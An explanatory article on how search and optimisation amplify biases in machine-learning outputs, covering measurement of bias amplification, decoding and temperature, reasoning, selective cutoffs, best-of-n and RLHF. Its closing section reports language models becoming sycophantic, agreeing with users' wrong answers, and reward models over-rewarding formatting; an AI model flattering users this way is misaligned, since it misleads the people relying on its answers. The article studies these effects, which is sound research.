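# How optimisation over large search spaces amplifies biases in training data

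## What does it mean for a model to amplify bias?

Machine-learning systems find patterns in past records and apply them to new cases. Many of those records show differences between groups of people, such as few women among chief executives or more arrests in the districts that police patrol most. A model that learns from such records may reproduce these differences in its outputs. Sometimes the differences are larger in the outputs than in the training data, which researchers call bias amplification.

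The standard example is *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which trained a model on imSitu, a collection of web images labelled with the activity shown and who performs it. The study used about 60,000 of these images, covering 212 activities that people perform. The cook was a woman in about 67% of the training images of cooking, but the model predicted a woman in 84% of the cooking images it had not seen before. For "serving", the share of women rose from 60% to 88%, and for "tuning", the share of men rose from 88% to 100%. The average shift towards the gender that already dominated an activity was 5 percentage points, though only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

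If the model had labelled 67% of the cooks as women, it would have reproduced the skew in its data. It labelled 84% as women, which amplified that skew. A model can also create a skew that its data lack, or reverse one that they contain. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares a medical language model's word probabilities for different patient groups with the word frequencies in the corpus, and attributes a skew to the model only where the two point in opposite directions. The audit classifies these cases as amplification, although reversing a pattern is not the same as enlarging it. A model's scores can also be biased when its training labels are not. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) splits the gap between a model's scores for male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same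 application into two terms, only one of which disappears when the labels are unbiased.

Newer models do much better on the kind of picture used in 2017. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six recent models on captioning photographs from COCO, the other image collection in the 2017 study. The error rates for men and women differed by less than 2 points in every model. Captions that avoided gendered words counted as correct, which lowers the error rate of any model that writes "person". A small gap on COCO also does not guarantee a small gap on other tasks. Phi-3.5-vision, one of the six, had a gap of 0.09 points on COCO but 36 points when it had to choose between "his" and "her" for a pictured worker.

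### What the system searches

Training data are recorded examples that each pair an input, such as a picture or a loan application, with a label giving the recorded answer. An objective is the numerical score that the system is built to maximise or minimise, usually the average error on those examples. The search space is the set of candidates the system selects from.

This kind of search happens at several levels. During training, an algorithm searches over possible values of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output, to reduce the average error. Developers then usually train several models with different designs and settings, compare them on data they have held back, and keep the best, as Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. The finished model may search again each time someone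 uses it. Zhao and colleagues' model scored each permitted combination of activity and participants for a picture and returned the highest-scoring one. A system that ranks job applicants and keeps the top ten works in much the same way.

At each of these levels, the search returns the option that scores best. An objective that rewards accurate labels has no term for the share of women among the cooks, so the search is not constrained to keep that share at 67%.

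The objective also tends to rest on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Colleges predict grade averages because they can't measure student success directly, and the health-care algorithm that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes used a patient's predicted cost as a measure of how sick the patient was. A more thorough search fits the proxy more closely, which helps only if the proxy tracks the quantity that matters.

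### How the skew gets into the data

Some skews accurately reflect the world. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched reality. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Even perfect measurement does not remove it, and whether a search engine should reproduce the figure is a question about values, which cannot be settled with data.

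Other skews come from sampling. About 45% of ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photos came from Pakistan or India. Even a representative sample can leave a model unreliable for a small group, because the sample contains few examples of that group.

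Labels can also be wrong more often for one group than for another. Arrests are used as a measure of crime, but they also reflect where the police were looking. Doctors more often miss conditions in women when the diagnosis depends on self-reported pain, so a diagnosis is a less accurate measure of who has the condition among women. With enough data, random errors that affect everyone equally average out, but errors that fall mostly on one group do not.

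The source of a skew determines what will fix it. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector fails more often on women and improves when she adds photographs of women. Her colleague also adds data, to a model that learns from managers' ratings of job candidates, but it doesn't improve because the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones. Balancing how often men and women appear with each label can also fail. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) tried this on imSitu and COCO and found almost no change in amplification, probably because unlabelled features still correlated with gender.

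### Measuring amplification

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

amplification = disparity in predictions − disparity in data

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, apply this measure to software that marks school science answers. The disparity is the share of high marks among fluent English speakers minus the share among pupils still learning English, calculated for both the human raters' marks and the software's. For the cooking pictures, women's lead over men was 34 points in the data (67 minus 33) and 68 in the predictions, so the amplification is 34 points. Zhao and colleagues track the share of one gender instead of the gap between the two, which makes the same shift 17 points. A score of zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, not that they are unbiased, as Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Systematic Study of Bias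 Amplification*. A negative score means that the predictions are less biased than the labels.

One number can hide two quite different faults. The 2017 model predicted both the activity and the gender. It could have reached 84% by labelling whatever a woman was doing as cooking, or by labelling whoever stood at a stove as a woman. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, pull these apart by holding one side at its recorded value while the other varies:

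- group to outcome: P(predicted outcome | recorded group) − P(recorded outcome | recorded group)
- outcome to group: P(predicted group | recorded outcome) − P(recorded group | recorded outcome)

They average each difference over all pairs of group and outcome, and flip the sign for pairs that occur together less often than they would by chance. A positive result therefore always means that the existing pattern has become stronger.

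The direction of bias amplification matters because it shows which part of a model to fix. In COCO, men appeared in 70% of the images with a keyboard, but among the images that the 2017 model labelled "keyboard", it labelled 83% "man". The fault lay in the gender predictor, which labelled the person a man in 78% of the images that really contained a keyboard, instead of 70%. The 83% figure can look as if the model associates men with technology, but when Wang and Russakovsky looked only at pictures of men, the model found keyboards in 0.20% of them, fewer than the true 0.32%. Working on the object detector would therefore not have fixed the problem.

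The older measure could also report an increase in bias as a decrease. COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women, so men appear in 56% of the oven pictures even though ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. Ovens therefore counted as male-leaning under the measure. When the model paired men with ovens even less often, it strengthened the link between ovens and women, but the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

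A more serious problem for the 2017 result is that much of the COCO figure came from the model's decision threshold. The model labelled 75.6% of the people "man", when 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold until the two shares matched, average amplification on the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction that Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification brought it down to 0.021. Wang and Russakovsky did this for COCO and not the cooking images, but their result shows that one adjustable setting can account for much of a model's apparent bias.

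### Four measures on one table

When a model decides who gets something, researchers usually also measure its decisions. Suppose a clinic uses a model to choose which patients see a specialist. The counts below are invented. Group B is a protected group, which means its members share a trait, such as race or sex, and law or ethics forbids unjustified differences based on that trait.

| | Group A | Group B |
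|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who are truly ill | 40 | 40 |
| Patients whose files record the illness | 40 | 30 |
| Patients the doctors used to refer | 40 | 20 |
| Patients the model refers | 40 | 25 |
| Truly ill patients the model refers | 32 | 20 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model picks, here 40% for group A and 25% for group B, the protected group. The disparate impact ratio is the protected group's rate divided by the other group's, which is 25/40, or 0.625. Equal selection rates would give a ratio of 1. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face has worse results for a protected group. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) traces this rule to US employment guidelines of 1978.

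The false-negative rate, the share of ill patients the model misses, is 20% in group A (8 of 40) and 50% in group B (20 of 40).

A model is calibrated across groups if the same score means the same chance of illness in each group. Among the patients the model refers, 80% are ill in each group, so a "high risk" flag means the same thing for both. Among those it does not refer, 13% are ill in group A and 27% in group B, a difference that an auditor who checked only the flagged patients would miss.

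### Compared with what?

Whether the clinic's model amplifies bias depends on the baseline, so a vendor and a critic could reach opposite conclusions with correct arithmetic. The model's gap between the groups is 15 points. The patients' files show a gap of 10 points, so the model amplifies the gap in the recorded data by 5. The true rates of illness are equal, so compared with the true outcomes, the model introduces all 15 points. The doctors it replaces left a gap of 20 points, so compared with the human process, the model reduces the disparity by 5.

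The 15 new points come from the model's errors. Wang and colleagues prove that amplification always equals the difference between the groups in false positives plus the difference in false negatives, each as a share of the whole group. The clinic's model refers 8 healthy patients in group A and 5 in group B, which accounts for 3 points. It also misses 12 more ill patients in group B than in group A, which accounts for the other 12.

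Published results vary just as widely with the choice of baseline. Wang and Russakovsky scored one set of outputs from a fill-in-the-blank language model for how strongly occupations swayed it towards one pronoun. The score was 0.137 against an even split of "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 against US employment statistics. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) also used employment as the baseline in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They showed four models pictures of faceless workers and made them choose a gender. The models answered "male" for 88 to 97% of the hairdressers, which reverses the pattern in the labour market, where 92% of hairdressers are women. The comparison leaves out the models' training images, so it doesn't show whether the models reversed the pattern in those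 too.

How much a model appears to amplify bias depends on which part of the recorded data it is compared with. Women made up 10% of the engineers drawn by the image generator Stable Diffusion, but 25% of the engineers in its training images. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Gender appeared in 68% of the captions for female mechanics, against 30% for male ones. The prompt "an engineer" doesn't mention gender, and among training images whose captions also left it out, 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the output. Over 62 occupations, average amplification fell from 12.57 percentage points to 4.35 when prompts were compared with similarly worded captions that didn't mention gender. The generated images were just as skewed under either comparison, but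 less of the skew could be attributed to the model under the second.

True outcomes are the natural baseline when they can be known, but they can also reflect injustice. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) discusses a distinction between "statistical bias", the difference between the world and the data about it, and "societal bias", the difference between the world as it should be and as it is. If group B were sicker because of bad housing, an accurate count of its illnesses would have no statistical bias but would still reflect societal bias.

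A model can therefore match its data exactly and still do harm. If the clinic's model referred 30 patients from group B instead of 25, its gap would be the same 10 points as in the files and its amplification relative to them would be zero, but at least ten ill people in group B would still get no referral. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, is a similar case. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in its scores at nearly every threshold, but at every realistic threshold they found a large racial gap in false positives, people whom the tool rated high risk but who did not reoffend.

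Cofone and Khern-am-nuai seem to reach the opposite verdict from the same public dataset. They trained a standard statistical model on COMPAS's own ratings. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be classed as high-risk in those ratings, and 2.66 times as likely in the new model's predictions (disparate impact ratios of 0.4821 and 0.3755). The two findings are compatible because the first compares COMPAS with recorded reoffending, while the second compares a new model with COMPAS. Neither uses true outcomes because, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out, reliable figures exist for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes.

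## Why does picking the most likely answer exaggerate a skew?

A model can learn the proportions in its data perfectly and still exaggerate them when it has to pick one answer. In an example from Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops*, two thirds of the female health-care workers in a collection of photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. The best a model can do is to give every picture a probability of 2/3 for "nurse" and 1/3 for "doctor".

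If the model always returns the more probable label, it labels every woman a nurse. It is right two thirds of the time, and no other rule is more accurate on these pictures. The model could instead sample, drawing each label at random in proportion to its probability. It would then label two thirds of the women as nurses, the same share as in the data, but its accuracy would fall to 2/3 × 2/3 for the nurses plus 1/3 × 1/3 for the doctors, or 56%. Always answering "nurse" is 11 points more accurate, but it labels none of the women as doctors.

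The trade-off between accuracy and skew gets worse as the two groups approach the same size. With 51% nurses, always answering "nurse" raises their share from 51% to 100% but improves accuracy by only 1 point. If a name badge in the picture shows the person's job, the model's probabilities are close to 0 and 1, and both methods return the same label. Picking the top answer therefore exaggerates a skew only where the model is uncertain.

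If the model's probabilities are within some distance δ of the true ones, sampling also guarantees that the share of any label among its outputs is within δ of the true share. Picking the top label doesn't guarantee this. In the example δ is zero, and the share of nurses is still wrong by 33 points. However, some classifiers that always return the top label behave like samplers, because they fit their training data so closely that they reproduce even the unpredictable labels. A new picture then tends to get the label of whichever training pictures it happens to resemble, and two thirds of those show nurses.

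### How a language model picks its words

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a decoding method turns those probabilities into text. Greedy decoding adds the most probable word to the text and repeats. Beam search keeps several unfinished sentences at once, and their number is the beam width. At each step it extends every sentence with possible next words, multiplies the word probabilities along each one, and keeps only the most probable few. At the end it returns the most probable sentence it has found. Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding. Both methods are mode-seeking, meaning they are designed to find the single most probable output.

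Suppose a model translates a sentence from a language with genderless pronouns, and gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4. The most likely next word is "left" in both cases, with a probability of 0.5 after "he" and 0.9 after "she". Greedy decoding picks the most likely word at each step, so it produces "he left", which has an overall probability of 0.30. A beam search of width 2 keeps both pronouns for another step and finds "she left", which has an overall probability of 0.36. Each method produces the same pronoun every time it translates the sentence, while sampling produces "he" in 60% of translations and "she" in 40%.

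Most systems have a setting called temperature that lets the user choose something in between. It raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model in the nurse example labels 67% of the women as nurses. At 0.5 the share is 80%, at 0.25 it is 94%, and near 0 it is 100%. Top-p sampling, another common setting, samples only from the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.6, "nurse" alone is enough to reach it, so the model again labels every woman as a nurse.

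### Pronouns in machine translation

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared beam search with sampling in a system that translated German into English. They matched the two methods on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Beam search normally scores much higher, so they trained its model for only a third of one pass through the training data, which lowered its score to sampling's 16.2. Sampling then produced "she" in 35% of the places where the human translation had it and "her" in 33%, compared with 4% and 2% for beam search. Beam search also replaced these words with male pronouns more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

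These figures can't isolate the effect of search, because the two systems used different models. A model trained on a third of its training data may not have learned when a German sentence needs "she" in translation, and might default to the more common pronoun under any decoding method.

Roberts and colleagues also tested fully trained models, changing only the decoding method. In translations into English from German and French, lower temperatures and beam search both raised the share of male pronouns, which were already the majority in the training text. In translations into German, the same changes raised the share of "sie", which the analysis counts as female. But "sie" also means "they" and "you", which makes it more common than the male "er". Both changes therefore favoured the more common pronoun, so the German result is better evidence about word frequency than about gender. Beam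 search also exaggerated how often source text was left untranslated. Sampling at a temperature of 1 nearly matched the training data, but it lowered the fully trained model's BLEU score by 14 points.

Developers often speed up translation by narrowing the beam and by reducing the computation the model itself needs. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) tested how these changes affect the translation of gender. They wrote English sentences that make a person's gender clear, such as "That physician is a funny lady!", and translated them into Spanish and German, where the word for "physician" must be masculine or feminine. Their standard model, with a beam width of 5, got the gender right in 80.9% of the Spanish sentences that fitted a stereotype and 44.2% of those that went against one.

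Combining several shortcuts (a beam width of 1, a simpler attention mechanism, which is the part of the model that relates words to each other, fewer layers and less precise numbers) cut translation time by about 80%. BLEU fell by only 6% for Spanish and 9% for German, so a developer who tracked only BLEU would have missed most of the loss in accuracy on the counter-stereotypical sentences. That accuracy fell from 44.2% to 34.9% for Spanish, a relative loss of 21%, and from 39.7% to 23.3% for German, a relative loss of 41%. Accuracy on the stereotypical sentences fell by about 10% in both languages.

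Narrowing the beam alone reduced the gap between the two kinds of sentence from 36.7 to 34.6 points for Spanish and from 28.0 to 25.8 for German, although in German both kinds got worse. Simplifying the attention mechanism alone widened the gap to 40.8 and 35.5 points. Simpler computation and wider search are therefore separate causes of bias, and either can occur without the other. The comparison doesn't test sampling, because a beam of width 1 still picks the top word every time.

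A wider beam does little harm in itself, and it can help if something other than probability makes the final choice. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, widened the beam from 4 to 20 on a test of gendered job titles, and accuracy slipped from 60.1% to 59.0% in German and from 47.8% to 46.4% in Spanish. They then searched the same 20 candidates for the translation whose gender best matched the English pronoun. Accuracy rose to 74.3% in German and 63.5% in Spanish, compared with 66.5% and 53.9% when they had only 4 candidates to choose from. The model had often found a correct translation but ranked a wrong one above it. (Best-of-n, which also generates many candidates and picks one by a separate score, is the subject of the next section.)

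### Does more randomness make answers fairer?

Raising the temperature makes a model pick its most likely answer less often, which often reduces the skew, but not by much. *B-score* (2025) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random digit 1,000 times. At a temperature of 0, it always gave the same answer. At 1.5, it still chose 7 about 40% of the time, four times as often as in a uniform choice. Sampling can only reproduce the model's own probabilities, which were already badly skewed. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tests the decisions of computer-game characters run by language models, raising the temperature of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0 to 1 improved its fairness score by about 5% at most.

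Sampling keeps less likely answers in the output, whether those are female doctors or insults, so it can also bring out bias that greedy decoding hides. If a model assigns a 10% probability to agreeing with an offensive statement, its output will never agree under greedy decoding but will agree one time in ten under sampling. This may be why *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of stereotypes in Nepal, found that models endorsed biased statements more often at higher temperatures. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in open-ended writing, where the settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text.

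The results for code are just as mixed. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no single temperature that minimised bias in all four models tested, and one model was least biased at 0.2, a low setting. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, asked models to write programs that score job applicants, students and patients, and counted the programs that added or deducted points for traits such as gender or race. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the share of biased programs from 51% to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B but made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B.

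Some tests partly undo the randomness they are meant to measure. *DIF* (2025) found no clear pattern across temperatures, but it kept the most common of three answers to each question, and a majority vote also favours the most likely answer. In the nurse example, sampling once labels 67% of the women as nurses, while taking the majority of three samples labels 74% as nurses.

Diffusion language models, a newer design, add another kind of setting. They start with a row of blanks and fill in one or more words at each step, in an order the user can influence. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) ran three of these models under 24 combinations of settings. Each question asked about two people. For example, one described a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a cab by phone and asked which was uncomfortable with the phone. Half the questions gave too little information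 to decide. For those, the bias score was the share of answers that followed the stereotype minus the share that went against it. Each model's score varied by more than 40% between settings, and the models' ranking from least to most biased also changed.

Two of the models, LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5, ran at a temperature of 0, so their results compare decoding speeds rather than greedy decoding with sampling. LLaDA-8B's bias score stayed between 0.121 and 0.126 when it filled in one word per step, whatever the other settings, but ranged from 0.095 to 0.153 when it filled in two, four or eight. Like the shortcuts in translation, the faster settings moved the measured bias in both directions. They also produced more answers in an unreadable format, up to a third of the total for LLaDA-8B. The bias score leaves those answers out, which may account for some of the variation.

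### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which is another way to use more computation to find a good answer. Whether this makes them more or less biased depends heavily on the test.

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, gave three open models descriptions of real people and asked them to predict income, reoffending or credit default. Each description came in two versions that differed only in the person's sex or race. The model's answer flipped between versions in 1.7% of about 41,000 pairs without reasoning and in 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed 620 flips and created 3,508, and it created more than it removed for every model and dataset. In the newly flipped pairs, reasoning turned near-identical judgements into confident opposite ones, with the average gap between the two versions' probabilities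 growing from 0.02 to 0.84.

Yet the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions rose in four of the nine combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one, and never changed by more than 3.5 points. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the group totals, so reasoning made these models' predictions about individuals less consistent without reliably biasing them against one group.

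Reasoning does reduce bias in some models on tests of stereotypes. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to pair, for example, words about careers or family with men's or women's names. A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Reasoning lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, though this compares two different models. The scores of Gemini and Llama barely changed. Reasoning did not weaken the models' associations for words unrelated to social groups, which suggests that it helps by triggering what a model has learned about stereotypes in particular.

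Telling a model to think step by step is unreliable. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about gender for which the right answer was always that there was too little information to tell. The instruction raised the share of right answers from 43% to 76% for a Llama model on one set of questions, but lowered it from 85% to 68% on another set for QwQ, a model trained to reason.

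In Sun and colleagues' coding tasks, reasoning cut the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%. Most of the drop came from four of the nine models, where the share fell from about 68% to about 20%, but code quality scores also fell by at least 24%. In the other five models, the share fell only from 61% to 56%. A broken or unfinished program may contain no scoring rule to count as biased, so part of the apparent improvement may just come from worse code.

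In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning went with slightly more wrong answers on bias tests (correlations with correctness of −0.15 to −0.23). Results got sharply worse when the model changed course three or more times with words such as "Wait". But switching the reasoning off altogether lowered accuracy by more than 10 points and worsened the bias scores. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) likewise found that repeated second-guessing was the strongest predictor of a stereotyped answer among the habits they tracked.

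A confusing question could produce both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, so neither finding means that length causes bias. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values sway their numerical estimates, reports a similar problem. Longer reasoning went with less bias in most of the models, but these models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold. That starting point could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

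Experiments that directly set the amount of reasoning avoid this problem, and they give little reason to think that more reasoning is harmful. When Sun and colleagues raised the limit on Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning from 64 to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), the share of biased programs fell from 56% to 35%, though code quality fell too. For Qwen3-8B, the share stayed between 62% and 66%. Ramineni and colleagues found that a smaller proportion of GPT-OSS-120B's errors followed a stereotype at medium reasoning effort than at low effort.

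A model's settings can change its answers a great deal without changing the differences between groups. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that turning reasoning on made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rate patients' pain higher but offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. Across the models in that audit, reasoning changed how the models treated patients overall more than it changed any difference by race or sex.

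## What happens when a search considers more candidates?

A search that considers more candidates can be more selective. An employer who hires half of all applicants takes people with ordinary scores, while one who hires one in 50,000 takes only those with the highest scores. If the scores contain a small error that favours one group, the error often skews the more selective employer's hires far more.

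### Small errors at the extremes

Suppose two groups of equal size have the same true quality, and each group's scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The scorer rates everyone in group B 0.3 standard deviations too low. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. For the heights of adult men, 0.3 standard deviations is about 2 cm.)

If the pass mark is group A's average, 50% of group A and 38% of group B pass, so group A's selection rate is 1.3 times group B's. If the pass mark is two standard deviations above that average, 2.3% and 1.1% pass, and the ratio is 2.1. At four standard deviations above it, 32 people per million pass in group A and 9 per million in group B, and the ratio is 3.7. The disparate impact ratio, which is group B's selection rate divided by group A's, falls from 0.76 to 0.27, although the scoring error stays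 the same.

The ratio rises because of the shape of the bell curve. At a score t standard deviations above group A's average, the height of group A's curve is proportional to exp(−t²/2), and the height of group B's to exp(−(t + 0.3)²/2). The first divided by the second is exp(0.3t + 0.045), which grows without limit as t increases. But the ratio grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. Raising the pass mark from two standard deviations to four moves the ratio from 2.1 to 3.7. To do that, the search has to become about 800 times more selective, keeping one candidate in 50,000 instead of about one in 60.

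Meanwhile the gap in percentage points shrinks from 12 to 1.2 to 0.002, because almost nobody passes. An auditor who tracks the ratio would report that the disparity is growing, while one who tracks the gap would report that it is disappearing. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which models hiring by panels of biased interviewers, shows a similar conflict. It divides a group's share of the hires by its share of the applicants. This ratio makes the same bias look larger when few applicants belong to the group, even though the bias then changes fewer hires. The bias also lowers the quality of hires, because favoured candidates get in with less true ability than the others need.

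These results depend on how the scores are distributed. The normal distribution thins out very quickly at the extremes, unlike some others. With an exponential distribution, the share of people above a score falls by the same factor for each extra point, so the same error produces the same ratio between the groups' selection rates at any pass mark. With a heavy-tailed distribution, such as book sales, the top few candidates are so far apart that an error of 0.3 hardly affects who wins. The table gives group A's selection rate divided by group B's. Group A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every distribution.

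| Distribution of scores | Pass mark at group A's average | 2 standard deviations above | 4 standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, group B rated 0.3 too low | 1.31 | 2.12 | 3.71 |
| Exponential, same error | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom), same error | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.23 |
| Normal, no average error, group B's scores 10% less spread out | 1.00 | 1.73 | 7.19 |

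A wider search can therefore increase a disparity, leave it unchanged or reduce it. The result depends on a part of the distribution that developers rarely know much about, because it contains so few people.

The last row of the table shows what can happen when the scorer has less data about group B. A well-fitted model that has little data about someone predicts a value close to the average, so group B's scores cluster there. The two groups have the same average score, and with the cutoff at that average they are selected at the same rate, so an auditor who checked only that cutoff would find nothing wrong. But with the cutoff four standard deviations above the average, the search picks members of group A seven times as often as members of group B.

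Less data can also have the opposite effect. Some scorers don't pull uncertain predictions towards the average, and instead make larger random errors for group B. If those errors spread group B's scores out by 10% more than group A's, the search picks members of group B 1.5 times as often as members of group A when the cutoff is two standard deviations above the average, and 4.4 times as often when it is four. This doesn't help group B much, because more of its selected members were picked because of random errors and will do worse than their scores suggest.

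### Best-of-n

Best-of-n applies this kind of selection to a language model's answers. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. The scorer is usually a reward model, which developers train on human judgements about which of two answers is better.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers have some trait, and the scorer always prefers an answer that has it. If a search samples n answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer lacks the trait only if all n answers lack it. The chosen answer therefore has the trait with probability 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which is 84% when n is 2 and 97% when n is 4.

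Unlike greedy decoding and beam search, best-of-n favours whatever the scorer rates highly. If the scorer always rated answers with a certain trait above those without it, a trait found in 10% of the model's answers would appear in 34% of the selected answers at n = 4 and 81% at n = 16. Best-of-n can therefore make a rare stereotype common, or correct a skew in the model if the scorer is skewed the other way.

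Real scores also depend on many other things, so any one trait has less effect on which answer wins. If half of the answers have the trait, and it adds 0.3 standard deviations to a normally distributed score, the winner has it 54% of the time with 2 candidates, 58% with 4 and 67% with 64.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact condition for best-of-n to make a trait more common, whatever the shape of the distribution. Each answer's value is the share of the model's answers that score no higher, raised to the power n − 1. The trait becomes more common if the average value is higher among answers that have it than among those that don't. At n = 2 this is a comparison of average ranks. At n = 64, an answer in the middle of the ranking has a value near zero, while one that beats 99% of the others has a value of 0.53. A trait whose answers usually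 score badly but occasionally score extremely well could therefore become rarer at n = 2 and more common at n = 64, and testing a scorer on typical answers would not reveal this.

### Training against a reward model

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers instead train the model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They also penalise it for moving too far from the base model, with a penalty strength usually written β. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) describes the ideal result of this training, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). If a trait adds Δ to the reward of every answer that has it, training multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(Δ/β).

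In this way, training can turn a mild human preference into a trait that nearly every answer has. Suppose people prefer the answer with the trait in 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Reward models usually express such a preference as the logarithm of the odds, so Δ is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If half of the base model's answers have the trait and β is 1, training raises the share to 60%, matching the raters' preference. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the share rises to 98%. A β of 0.1 is not extreme, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used it for one of the training methods in *From Lists to Emojis*.

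Faria and Smith also derive a rough conversion between the two methods. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-n resembles training with a β that shrinks roughly as 1/√(2 ln n). By their formula, choosing from 64 candidates is like training with a β of about 0.45 standard deviations of the reward, while matching a β of 0.1 standard deviations would take more than 10²¹ candidates. Training can therefore push a model much further towards a reward model's preferences than any practical amount of selection. In practice, training often stops short of the ideal result, so the formula shows the direction of the push but doesn't predict how far a given model will move.

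The clearest measurements concern formatting. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give higher scores to bold text and lists by adding a small number of biased comparisons to its data. They then used it to pick the highest-scoring of n answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

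These increases are small for a reward model that scored the bold version higher in 83% of otherwise identical pairs. Choosing between two candidates on bold text alone would have raised the share to 67%. Real answers also differ in content, length and tone, which can outweigh formatting in the reward model's score.

Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama that used bold text in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. After several rounds of training on its own answers, as ranked by a reward model, it used bold text in 27% and lists in 56%. A single round of training on a fixed set of answers raised bold text to only 4%. The selection and training experiments used different starting models, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts.

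Very little bad data was also enough to produce the bias. The reward model preferred lists in 51% of pairs when its training data contained no answers with lists, and in 77.5% when comparisons that favoured lists made up 0.7% of the data. Removing every example with bold text did not fully remove the preference for bold text, which the model still showed in 57.5% of pairs.

### Flattery, length and borrowed values

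Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, provides a better test of whether the scorer determines the direction of the change. For questions in which the user suggests a false answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n with the same reward model increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

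Averaging the results over all the questions would have hidden both effects. Over the full set, a version of the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before RLHF.

Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the people who compare answers. But raters could prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours corrections, because the result depends on the average log-odds of their preferences. A few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement.

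Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy in all five reward models they tested in *One Bias After Another*. They kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24 to 63% of cases. Four of the five were recent models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, so the problem persists despite several years of work on it.

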